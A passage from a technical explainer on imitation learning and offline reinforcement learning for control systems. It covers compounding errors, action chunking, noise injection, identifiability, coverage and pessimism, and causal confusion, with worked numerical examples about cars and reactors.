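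8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward for a drive, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that is 14% of R, and T does not appear in the formula at all.

The table above is still correct because it keeps e fixed as the drive gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed. If 10% of drives contain exactly one mistake, e is 0.001 for drives of 100 steps but about 0.00008 for drives of 1,200. If the network uses the same weights at every step, a longer demonstration also gives it more to learn from.

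The result holds only if R stays fixed as T grows and the network can represent the expert's policy. If every step is worth one point, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T. Training a separate policy for each step, with no shared weights, adds another factor of T. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

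Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the favourable conditions, no method can improve on this growth for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. They still expect querying to help in practice, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert, and they think the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

In one set of experiments, imitators learned from runs of different lengths, with the total reward scaled to the same range. The tasks were Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and BeamRider, an Atari game with a few discrete actions. As the runs got longer, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

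### When actions are continuous

The guarantee is hard to apply to a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the quadratic bound and the work of Foster, Block and Misra require exact agreement with the expert. A learner with n noise-free samples of a curve of limited steepness can get within about 1/n of it everywhere that matters and still never hit the exact value. If every mismatch counts as an error, the error rate is then 1 and the bounds guarantee nothing. Rounding the angles to a fixed list would restore exact agreement, but the rounding error can grow in the closed loop.

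Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the distance between the actions, and they start from plants that seem harmless. They call a plant stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, up to a constant factor. They assume that the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and that the expert is smooth and deterministic.

Even so, they construct problems in which the controller's error in use over T steps is at least 1.05^T times its error on the expert's states, up to constant factors and a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. The result covers every controller that responds smoothly to the current state alone, with or without random noise of a fixed size. It also covers every training method that uses only the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, because the proof depends on what the recordings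 contain.

The proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings. The numbers here are one instance of the pair. Each plant has two quantities, p and q, and the controller sets an input u that acts on p (a second input acts on q):

- Plant A: next p = 1.125p + 0.1875q + u
- Plant B: next p = −0.969p + 0.1875q + u

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, p would grow by 12.5% a step by itself, but it also pushes q down, which pulls p back. Each expert immediately cancels the effects of both p and q, applying u = −1.125p − 0.1875q in plant A and u = 0.969p − 0.1875q in plant B. The experts react to p in opposite directions, but p is always zero in the demonstrations that show their reaction to q, so both recordings show only u = −0.1875q.

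An imitator that copies this has to choose its own response to p, say ap. The term −0.1875q cancels the link through which q kept plant A steady, so p now changes by a factor of 1.125 + a per step in plant A and a − 0.969 in plant B. To keep p from growing, plant A needs a below −0.125 and plant B needs a above −0.031, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.078, p grows in size by a factor of 1.047 per step in either plant, or almost a hundredfold over 100 steps. Doing nothing would keep both plants steady but would not imitate the expert's response to q.

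In another region of the state space, the expert follows a curve that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly. The small error that remains there initially pushes the plant away from p = 0. The result depends on the plant being unknown, because a learner that knew the plant could choose a stabilising response.

The result is worse for unstable plants. The error can grow as 2^T over T steps, or about a thousandfold in ten steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This holds for every controller, including those that are irregular, random or dependent on the past. However, the theorem requires a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

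### Ways around the lower bound

The stable case has exceptions, which Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate with a single quantity x. At each step the plant multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and adds the controller's action. Which factor applies is unknown to the learner. A smooth controller fails for one factor or the other. A controller that alternates between the actions 1.1x and −1.1x succeeds with both, because one of the two actions brings x to exactly zero. At worst, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.022 and then becomes zero at the next step. This plant is unstable, but the paper shows that the same tricks also work on the stable pair.

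A controller that remembers one step can work out the sign from what happened and act on it, though networks that see their own past actions may learn to repeat them. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss also works. Each toss has a 50% chance of bringing x to zero, so after ten tosses only one run in 1,024 has not reached zero, but in that run x may be far from zero. Finally, the response may switch direction abruptly at certain distances from zero, which violates the smoothness condition.

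Some methods popular in robotics have these properties. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step to produce an action, so its randomness can vary with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues tried one on their hard stable plant, and it kept closer to the expert than ordinary behaviour cloning did. Committing to several actions at a time helped further. But random inputs beat every learned controller, because the plant settles down unless something disturbs it systematically. During training, the ordinary controller's loss on held-out expert data fell while its error in use rose, so choosing the version with the lowest validation loss would have meant choosing a bad one.

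These are deliberately constructed worst cases, but the Walker2d result, with continuous actions, showed no visible penalty for length. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that cloning is safe on stable plants, but it does not predict how often cloning fails.

Better data can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning with a smooth controller has an error that grows only in proportion to T, even on unstable plants, if the expert stabilises them, the error on expert data is small enough, and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first. Spread out means that the states have a smoothly varying probability density and seldom lie near its edge. In the two-plant example, p would then vary in the recordings, which would show the two experts' opposite responses. A skilled expert makes the spread condition harder to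 meet, because good control keeps the states close together.

### Playing several actions without looking

Zhang and colleagues study remedies that don't require querying an expert repeatedly. The first is action chunking, in which the controller predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes all of them before observing again.

Executing actions in chunks helps on a stable plant because the danger comes from the feedback between the plant and an imperfect controller. While the controller isn't reacting, the plant's own stability shrinks any deviation. The chunk has to be long enough for this shrinkage to outweigh the error the next decision adds. If deviations shrink by 10% a step, a tenfold reduction takes 22 steps and a hundredfold reduction takes 44, so even a much worse controller needs only a moderately longer chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough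 chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the run. The proof assumes that the chunks come from a controller that would stabilise some imagined plant, not necessarily the real one.

The first experiment used the hard stable plant again, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Controllers with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all reached a training error of at most one millionth. In use, errors still compounded in controllers that observed the plant too often. Longer chunks reduced this compounding, even though the experiment did not enforce the assumption about an imagined plant.

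The second experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Zhang and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a deterministic program that saw the full state. This was meant to rule out hidden information and demonstrators who solve a task in several ways, which are both common explanations for the success of chunking. They trained three networks for each setting and tested each one 50 times. Playing more of the predicted actions raised the success rate considerably up to a point, then lowered it. Predicting a long sequence but playing only its first action helped much less.

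The arm suits chunking because its actions are target positions. A fast low-level controller drives the arm to each target, so the arm and this controller together form a stable plant for the network to control. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking was disastrous on it.

The lane-keeping car is closer to the runner. With the steering wheel held still, a heading error does not shrink. A chunk of 16 steering angles lasts 0.8 seconds. In that time, a car at 90 km/h travels 20 metres, and if it points one degree off course, it moves 35 centimetres sideways. Chunking would make more sense if the network output positions in the lane and a separate controller used its own position measurements to steer towards them.

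### Disturbing the expert on purpose

For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected. While the expert drives, a computer adds a small random amount to each action before it reaches the plant, but the log stores the action the expert intended. The car wanders slightly and the driver corrects it, so the recording contains many corrections. The car physically enters the kind of situations that Pomerleau's program drew.

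The noise enters the plant through the controls, as the network's future errors will, so a random steering angle pushes the car in the same directions as a wrong one. The directions in which the plant amplifies a push most also get the most data. If the expert's responses and the plant are smooth, the spread of states around the undisturbed path is approximately σ²W, where σ is the size of the noise and W, the controllability Gramian, is a matrix that describes how far pushes through the controls carry the state in each direction. Directions that the controls barely affect get little data, but they need little because the network's errors barely affect them either. The method therefore needs less excitation than identifying a plant, for which control engineers want every direction excited.

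Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to half the demonstrations and leaving the rest clean keeps the error in use at most proportional to T/σ² times the error on the demonstrations, instead of exponential in T. The expert has to stabilise the plant. More noise is better, but it must stay below a limit set by how sharply the plant and the policies curve.

Half of the runs are clean because random pushes on many control inputs nearly always have about the same total size, so a disturbed plant is hardly ever exactly on the expert's path. A network could match the expert in every disturbed state and still be wrong on the path itself. This mattered less in the HalfCheetah experiments than the theory suggests, as the share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

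Recording the intended action mattered far more. With noise of about 0.4 on each input (inputs range from −1 to 1), networks trained on the noisy actions failed badly, while networks trained on the intended actions did better than they had with less noise. On HalfCheetah, networks trained on disturbed demonstrations also did as well as those trained with DAgger on the same total number of runs, but DAgger had to split its runs into five rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early networks drove the robot into unhelpful states.

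In all of these tests the expert was a program that responded instantly and never tired. A human driver takes a fraction of a second to notice a disturbance, so the intended action in the log may be a response to a state that has already passed. Safety also limits how strong the noise can be. The humanoid falls over when the noise is too strong, and Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit at the point where falls cut the recorded time to 80% of the maximum. They add that random disturbances may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

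The noise also limits how far from the path the examples reach. If a driver removes 20% of any deviation from the lane's centre at each step, and the noise adds an independent push with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the deviations settle at a standard deviation of 5/√(1 − 0.8²), or 8.3 cm. The log will then contain many corrections from within 17 cm of the centre and almost none from half a metre away. A network that stays close to the expert's path may never need corrections from that far out, but a gust of wind or one large error could still push it there.

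## Actions the data never tried

A well-tuned controller responds to the same deviation with the same action. Its log can cover years and still contain only one action for each state, so an offline learner can't determine from it what other actions would have done. Adding noise to the actions, as Zhang and colleagues did, would supply examples of other actions, but operators of a working plant rarely allow it.

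### One log, two plants

Let x be the difference between a reactor's temperature and its target, and let u be the change in heating power. One step later the difference is

x′ = ax + bu,

where the engineer does not know a or b. In reality a = 1.2, so a deviation grows by 20% a step if nobody intervenes, and b = 1. The controller that produced the log always applied u = −0.7x. Substituting this gives x′ = (a − 0.7b)x, and the log shows deviations halving at every step. That fixes a − 0.7b at 0.5 and nothing else. The values a = 0.15 and b = −0.5 fit just as well as the real ones.

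| | x | u | Next x if a = 1.2, b = 1 | Next x if a = 0.15, b = −0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In the log | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In the log | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never tried | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |

For the second pair, the ideal response is u = 0.3x, which would remove any deviation in one step. In the form u = −kx, its gain k is −0.3, while the gain in the log is 0.7. On the real reactor, this response multiplies the deviation by 1.5 at each step, so a deviation of one degree grows to 58 degrees after ten steps.

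Knowing that heating warms the reactor rules out a negative b, but a = 0.57 and b = 0.1 also fit the log. The ideal response for that pair is u = −5.7x, which multiplies the real deviation by −4.5 at each step. The harmful positive values of b are those that understate the effect of heating by a factor of three or more.

Another year of records from the same controller would not help, because disturbances would vary x but u would still be −0.7 times x. Control engineers call the plant "not identifiable" from such a log, meaning that different coefficients would produce exactly the same records. A single departure from the rule can distinguish the two plants. If the heating is left unchanged at x = 1, the next deviation is 1.2 for the real plant and 0.15 for the other. A period with a different gain also works. Under u = −0.5x, the deviation is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, so a − 0.5b =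 0.7. Combined with the equation for the original gain, this gives b = 1 and a = 1.2. The most useful records may therefore come from the hours when somebody retuned the controller or ran the plant by hand.

### How much variation is enough

The technical name for sufficient variation in the inputs is persistency of excitation. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) writes the test as a matrix. The first row holds the input sequence, the second row holds the same sequence shifted by one step, and so on for K rows. The input is persistently exciting of order K if the matrix has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. For the five inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and K = 3, the matrix is

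| | | |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

so a single pulse has order 3, the highest possible for five inputs. A constant input makes all rows identical and has order 1. The reactor's inputs, −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on, also have order 1, because each row is half the row above.

In 2005 Jan Willems and colleagues worked out how much excitation a linear plant needs, in a result now known as the fundamental lemma. The plant must not change over time, and it must be controllable, which means that some sequence of inputs can bring it to any state. Let n be the number of state variables. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then a sequence of L inputs and outputs is possible for the plant exactly when it is a weighted sum of L-step stretches of the recorded run. In the notation of *Optimal Data-Driven Prediction and Predictive Control using Signal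 Matrix Models* (2024), the matrices H_u and H_y hold the recorded stretches of inputs and outputs, and the condition is that some vector g satisfies

u = H_u g and y = H_y g.

One recorded run can thus replace the plant's equations. A planner only has to search over g.

The run can be short. According to *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (2022), excitation of order K with m inputs takes at least K(m + 1) − 1 steps. A car steered gently at constant speed has roughly linear sideways motion with four state variables: position, heading, sideways speed and rate of turn. Predicting one second of driving, or 20 steps, requires order 24 and therefore at least 47 steering angles, which the car records in less than two and a half seconds. Noise greatly increases that number, but a few minutes of deliberate weaving may still contribute more than thousands of hours of smooth driving.

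*A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves that for any input of order less than n + L, some controllable plant could have produced a run that does not represent all its possible behaviour, so the requirement cannot be lowered for all plants. A lower order may still be enough for a particular plant. *A note on input signal generators* shows that data from an input of order below L never represent all of a plant's behaviour, while between L and n + L, whether they do depends on the starting state.

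Noise complicates the test on real logs because it can hide a lack of excitation. Coulson, van Waarde and Dörfler (2022) point out in *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* that slight noise can give a matrix full rank. Suppose a faulty meter records the reactor's second input as −0.351 instead of −0.35. The two logged rows of the table now determine a and b uniquely, but the solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0. An engineer who trusted it would conclude that heating has no effect and that the reactor settles by itself, and might switch the controller off.

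Coulson and colleagues therefore require the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how far it is from losing rank, to exceed a set bound. The size of the variation matters as well as its pattern. If random disturbances with standard deviation s act on the reactor, and an engineer adds independent pushes with standard deviation d to the heating, the estimate of b has a standard error of about s/(d√N) after N steps. With pushes a tenth as large as the disturbances, the standard error is about 1 after 100 steps, as large as b, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps.

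### Stabilising a plant without identifying it

Designing a controller does not always require a full model of the plant. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) considers all the linear plants that could have produced a given log. A controller that stabilises all of them also stabilises the real plant, which is one of them.

The recorded states form the columns of a matrix X, the inputs those of U, and the next states those of Y. Identifying a plant with n state variables and m inputs requires X and U, stacked, to have rank n + m. Stabilising it from the data requires a matrix V such that XV is the identity matrix and the system with state matrix YV is stable, meaning that its deviations die out. Every plant (A, B) that fits the data satisfies Y = AX + BU, and multiplying by V gives YV = A + B(UV). The controller u = UVx therefore produces the same stable closed loop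 for all of these plants, even if A and B differ.

In one of the paper's examples, the real plant has two state variables and one input, and is unstable without control. Only two transitions were recorded, from the states (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), with an input of −1 both times. Identifying the plant requires data of rank 3, which two transitions cannot supply, so two numbers in its equations could take any value. The controller u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ still stabilises every plant that fits the data, because the unknown numbers cancel.

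Stabilising a linear system without identifying it requires only slightly fewer measurements. *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (2022) gives the minimum for a system with n state variables and m inputs as n samples for stabilisation and n + m for identification. A plant with 20 state variables and three inputs would therefore need at least 20 samples for stabilisation and 23 for identification.

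The theorem is also more limited than it may sound, because V can only combine inputs that the log contains. In the example, −x₁ − 0.5x₂ is the linear rule that matches both recorded inputs. For the reactor, every input was −0.7 times the state, so every possible V leads back to u = −0.7x, and the log can be used to prove stability only for the existing controller. Under u = kx the deviation changes by a factor of 0.5 + b(k + 0.7), and for any k other than −0.7, some b makes that factor larger than 1. If an engineer knows from another source that b lies between −2 and 2, every k less than 0.25 away from −0.7 is safe.

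The data may not be enough to choose a stabilising controller, even if each plant that fits the data can be stabilised separately. If the only record is that an input of 1 moved the state from 0 to 1, then x′ = x + u and x′ = −x + u both fit, but no controller u = kx with a fixed k stabilises both. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of plants that likewise have no stabilising k in common.

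A log can contain enough information to find a controller that stabilises a plant but not enough to find the best one. Van Waarde and colleagues show that linear quadratic regulation, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs, needs essentially the same data as identifying the plant. These results assume noise-free measurements. *Data-driven stabilization of continuous-time systems with noisy input-output data* (2026) extends the approach to noisy records, where a controller has to stabilise every plant that fits the data within the noise.

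### What carries over to nonlinear plants

The reactor problem also occurs in nonlinear plants. If a plant follows x′ = f(x,u) and every logged action is u = π(x), the records determine f(x,π(x)) in the visited states but not the effect of any other action.

The fundamental lemma does not carry over in general, because rich variation at one setting no longer reveals the plant everywhere. Engineers often test plants by switching the input at random between two levels, say −1 and 1. A long enough sequence of this kind meets the rank condition for a linear plant. But consider the plant

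x′ = 0.5x + u + c(1 − u²).

When the input u is always −1 or 1, the last term is zero, so the records are the same whether c is 0.1 or 100. If u is later set to 0, c affects the state at every step.

*Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* lists versions of the lemma for several wider classes of plant. One class has linear equations whose coefficients vary with a parameter, as a car's steering response varies with speed. Another consists of differentially flat plants, whose states and inputs one can calculate from a suitable output and its later values. For some other plants, kernel regression gives approximate trajectories. The inputs still have to vary within each operating regime that matters, so an engineer can't use data from gentle steering on a dry road to predict how a car handles when its tyres slide.

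### The density ratio

Offline reinforcement learning seeks the most rewarding policy from a fixed log. It faces the same problem of untried actions in plants that can't be described with a few equations. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), trying out actions in process engineering may be too expensive, dangerous or impractical, so the data come from historical operation.

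Actions missing from the data can be better than the recorded ones. *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes many real logging policies as hand-written routines with a rigid structure and systematic faults. Its experiments imitate these policies with a routine that reaches a target by adjusting one coordinate at a time. If the target is 3 units to the right and 4 units up, the routine travels 7 units, while a diagonal move, which the routine never makes, would cover only 5.

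Coverage coefficients are based on the density ratio d(s,a)/μ(s,a), which is how often the new controller is in state s and takes action a, divided by how often that combination appears in the data. Suppose the new controller and the recorded drivers reach a certain state equally often, but the controller brakes there 30% of the time and the drivers braked 0.1% of the time. The ratio for braking is then 300. In 100,000 visits to that state, the drivers braked 100 times, while the new controller would brake about 30,000 times. An average over the drivers' braking records therefore has a random error about 17 times (the square root of 300) as large as an average over the controller's. If the same mismatch occurs at two successive moments, and the drivers' choices were independent, the ratio for the whole sequence is 90,000.

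Concentrability means that a single finite number C bounds this ratio for every policy, step, state and action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* treats coverage as a factor that multiplies the amount of data required. This factor is 1 for a learner that can explore, because it can collect the data it needs for coverage, whereas an offline learner is limited to the coverage of its existing dataset.

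### Why training prefers overrated actions

Many offline methods learn a function Q(s,a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over all actions a′, including those that never occur in the log. For them Q is an extrapolation.

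The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the expected maximum is 1.54, or 2.51 with a hundred actions. The target for the previous step includes this maximum, so the error passes to earlier steps. If errors of the same size enter at each of 20 steps and the discount factor γ is close to 1, the estimate for the first step is about 31 too high.

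A controller that learns by trial and error will try an overrated action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. Offline training lacks this correction, and the resulting choices can be very bad. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has so many records that its estimate is nearly exact, while nine others are worth 0 and their estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. In 79% of cases, at least one of the nine has an estimate above 1, and the controller picks one of them instead of the best action.

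### Pessimism and its price

The usual remedy is to exclude or penalize actions that the data support poorly. In 2019 Scott Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the maximum to actions that were likely under a generative model of the log. Other methods subtract a penalty from Q. When Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the penalty as roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of records. An action with 10 records thus has a penalty about 32 times as large as one with 10,000. A common shortcut is to train two networks and use the lower estimate. This equals the average of the two estimates minus half the difference between them, so disagreement acts as the penalty.

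Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, builds the penalty into training. As Che writes it, the method minimises

α × (average of Q over actions drawn from ν) + ½ × (average squared difference between Q and its target on the log).

Here ν is a chosen distribution over actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

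Q(s,a) = target − α × ν(a|s)/β(a|s),

where β(a|s) is the share of action a among the records for state s. If ν follows the new controller, the penalty for braking is α × 0.3/0.001, or 300α. The density ratio has become the penalty. Neural networks follow this formula only loosely, because changing one estimate also changes others. Che adds that the update does not confine its estimates to a region that probably contains the true values, as methods with proofs do.

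In the example with ten actions, subtracting two standard deviations reduces the chance of picking a worthless action from 79% to about 2%, if the well-recorded action has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if one of the other nine actions is really worth 2, the penalty also reduces the chance that the controller rates it above the well-recorded action, from 84% to 21%. A pessimistic controller usually rejects the better action along with the worthless ones because its records are not enough to distinguish them.

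### Covering every policy or one good policy

Concentrability is hard to satisfy because it must hold even for bad policies. Che gives the example of the board game Go, in which some policy can reach almost any combination of position and move. The ratio can be large even when the data is spread evenly. If each of a million combinations receives a millionth of the data, and a policy is certain to be in one of them at a given step, the ratio of the policy's probability to the data's is a million.

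Single-policy coverage bounds the ratio for one policy only. Human driving logs can meet this condition for a careful driver even if they contain no deliberate swerves. Pessimism makes this weaker condition useful because it keeps the controller from abandoning the covered policy for overrated actions elsewhere. For problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, Che describes a guarantee that the learned controller's shortfall against the covered policy is at most proportional to C/√n, where n is the amount of data and C is that policy's coverage coefficient. With a C of 300 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires 90,000 times as much data. That figure comes from an upper bound, and matching the number of braking records would take only 300 times as much data.

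Under single-policy coverage, a learned controller can do better than the policy that collected the data, because the covered policy can be a new one. Che describes the aim more narrowly, as matching the policy that collected the data. Suppose half the recorded drivers take a first bend well and a second bend badly, and the other half do the reverse. If they all arrive at the second bend in similar states, a policy that takes both bends well uses the good actions at each bend only twice as often as the data does, a ratio of 2. It would beat every driver in the log using only actions they tried.

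### Good coverage can still be too little

Even data that covers every policy, a condition called concentrability, does not guarantee that learning succeeds. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability is not enough when the only other condition is realizability, meaning that the set of functions the learner chooses from includes the correct Q. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

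Their problems have S states, two actions and a C of at most 16. The learner has only two candidate functions, and for every policy, one of them gives the correct values. Still, any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward in at least one of these problems. This threshold grows tenfold when the number of states grows a thousandfold. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of samples is enough for all of the problems.

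The proof uses logs that include states no policy can reach. The learner cannot tell which states are unreachable, and the records of those states create false correlations with the reachable ones. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include records of it standing on a shelf. Developers who start simulated runs from arbitrary positions could create the same problem.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove a version in which all the data come from real policies. The number of samples must then grow either with a power of S or exponentially in C or in the effective length of a run. The exponential term in C is 2^(C/32), up to a constant, which is 4 for C = 64 and about a million for C = 640, so the bound is weak for logs with good coverage.

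Learning becomes possible again under stronger conditions, such as Bellman completeness, which means that the training target computed from any candidate function must also be a candidate. Adding a single function to the set can break this condition, so a larger network is not necessarily safer. Another way to restore learning is to keep complete runs instead of separate transitions. The table gives some of the combinations that Che collects, mostly for functions that are linear in known features. "Enough" means that the amount of data required does not depend on the number of states.

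| Candidate functions include | Log covers | Form of the log | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values of every policy | Every policy | Separate transitions | No |
| Correct values of every policy | Every policy | Complete runs | Yes |
| The target computed from any candidate | Every policy | Either | Yes |
| All values, in a plant linear in known features | One policy | Complete runs | Yes |
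| Correct values of one policy | One policy | Complete runs | No |

The second row is consistent with the theorem about data from real policies, because that theorem concerns transitions drawn separately. Complete runs show the actual sum of rewards over many steps, so the learner depends less on its own estimates. But the number of runs needed for the second row's result can still be enormous, because it grows with the fourth power of C and the seventh power of the run's length. For 20 steps, the factor from length alone is 1.28 billion.

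### Counting how often the controller leaves the data

A maximum ratio is a crude measure, since one untried action that the controller takes once in a million runs makes it infinite. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, replaces it with a probability. The setting is a planner that uses a learned model of the plant. Let η be the model's average prediction error per run under the logging policy, measured in bits above the best possible predictor. Choose any threshold c of at least 1, and let δ(c) be the probability that a run of the new policy ever reaches a situation and action with a density ratio above c. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the policy's average reward is wrong by at most

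δ(c) + √(½ × ln 2 × c × η).

Suppose η is 0.0001 bits. If 2% of runs meet a ratio above 300, the bound is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. If 5% of runs meet a ratio above 30, it is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Both bounds hold, and the second is tighter. The actions that count toward δ(c) may be entirely absent from the log. A run with such actions counts only once, however many steps the controller then spends outside the data.

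Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. If the log contains only a safe action and the new policy takes an untested one with probability q, a model that makes no errors on the log can still misestimate the policy's reward by exactly q.

Model exploitation can occur even when the model's error on the log is tiny. In one of the paper's examples, a run is a series of yes-or-no choices, which the logging policy makes at random. Every sequence of choices yields a reward half the time except one, which yields a reward a quarter of the time. The model predicts three quarters for that sequence. With 20 choices, the logging policy produces that sequence about once in a million runs, so η is less than a millionth of a bit, yet the planner chooses it every time.

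A model can also underestimate the value of an untried action. If the log contains only a safe action worth 0.5, and the model predicts 0.1 for an untried action that is worth 0.9, the planner chooses the safe action and loses 0.4. The bound on a planner's loss therefore adds the model's errors on the policy the planner selects and on the best policy, so the data have to cover both.

This single-author preprint has limited practical use for now. Suwandi does not claim that one can estimate δ(c) from a finite log. The ratios also compare entire histories, so they are much larger than single-state ratios when the controller differs from the log at many steps.

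### A benchmark with conservative logs

Many of the data sets on which researchers first compared offline methods came from policies that explored freely. *NeoRL* (2021) instead provides small data sets from cautious policies. It reports, from experience applying the methods in practice, that safety rules out collecting data with a highly exploratory policy, so the data cover only a narrow range of actions. It counts a learned policy as effective only if it beats the policy already in use.

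*NeoRL-2* (2025) adds delays, outside influences and safety constraints. In a water treatment plant, for instance, the distance between pumps delays the effect of an action. Such delays make coverage harder, because if a valve takes ten steps to have its effect, the state has to include the last ten settings and the log has to cover combinations of them. Polixir's *Dataset Card for NeoRL-2* lists seven data sets with simulators for testing the learned policies. The Pipeline and Simglucose tasks have long delays, and other challenges in the collection include data from traditional rule-based control and severe shortages of data.

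*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compared a new method, ACPO, with seven earlier ones on these tasks. ACPO scored best on four of the seven data sets and had the highest total. The strongest earlier method was TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021), which maximises Q while penalising distance from the logged action. It did better overall than conservative Q-learning and than RAMBO and MOBILE, which both learn a model of the plant.

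The success of such a simple rule suggests that, with narrow logs, much of the benefit comes from staying close to the recorded actions. The reactor log led to the same advice. However, ACPO was not the best algorithm on three of the seven data sets, and beating other algorithms is an easier test than beating the controller already in use.

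## Missing sensors and unrecorded variables

Staying close to an expert's recorded actions works only if the controller can tell which one suits the current situation. A driver can feel a wet road through the steering wheel and hear it in the tyres, but the lane-keeping car's log contains only images, speeds and steering angles. The log may cover every speed on every kind of bend without recording why the driver slowed down.

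Information can be missing in four ways:

| What is missing | Example on the car | Effect on a controller trained from the log |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity nobody measured | Tread depth, unknown to the driver as well | The same action leads to different outcomes |
| A quantity the expert perceived but the log omits | Wetness, which the driver felt | The same recorded situation comes with different expert actions |
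| Anything outside a sensor's range or field of view | A stop line 65 m ahead, when the camera resolves road markings only up to 50 m | The expert brakes before the image gives any reason to |
| A sensor that worked in training but is absent, late or faulty in use | A camera that goes black or freezes | The controller receives inputs that never occurred in training |

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) likewise separates hidden variables that the expert observes from those the expert does not. If a driver doesn't know that the tyres are worn and brakes as if they were new, a network can copy the driver perfectly, including the resulting overruns. But if the driver feels that the road is wet and brakes earlier, a network without that information can't learn when to do the same. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence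 Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, cite earlier "no-go" results for the second case. If a feature influences the expert but leaves no trace in the learner's inputs, the learner may be unable to work out what the expert's actions respond to.

### Braking on a road that may be wet

Suppose a driver starts braking 40 m before a stop line on a dry road and 65 m before it on a wet one, and 20% of the records are wet. The controller has no input that shows wetness, so it has to use one braking distance b for both. The average squared error is

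0.8(b − 40)² + 0.2(b − 65)²,

which is smallest at b = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 = 45 m. The controller brakes 5 m early on dry roads and 20 m too late on every wet one. If the car needs all 65 m to stop at a steady deceleration in the wet, it crosses the line at 55% of its original speed.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the network's estimate of 45 m more precise but does not correct its error. The recorded braking distances have a standard deviation of 10 m, so the standard error of the estimate is about 1 m after 100 records and 0.1 m after 10,000.

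The mistake depends on the training objective. Minimising the absolute error gives 40 m, the median. A network that learns the probabilities and samples from them brakes at 40 m on 80% of wet approaches. If training penalises each metre of late braking more than four times as heavily as a metre of early braking, the best braking distance becomes 65 m. This distance is safe on both surfaces, but the car brakes 25 m early on every dry road.

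Offline reinforcement learning can do worse than imitation here. Suppose the reward favours late braking as long as the car stops before the line. In the log, braking at 40 m always succeeded because drivers did it only on dry roads, so the algorithm chooses 40 m on wet roads too. Wetness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and its outcome. Pessimism about rare actions does not prevent this error, because 80% of the records are stops from 40 m. If the drivers had chosen between the two distances by coin toss, a fifth of the attempts to stop from 40 m would have failed, and the risk would have been visible in the log.

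### When an extra input hurts

Adding some inputs makes a cloned controller worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but a network that relies on it won't start braking on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to use other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road.

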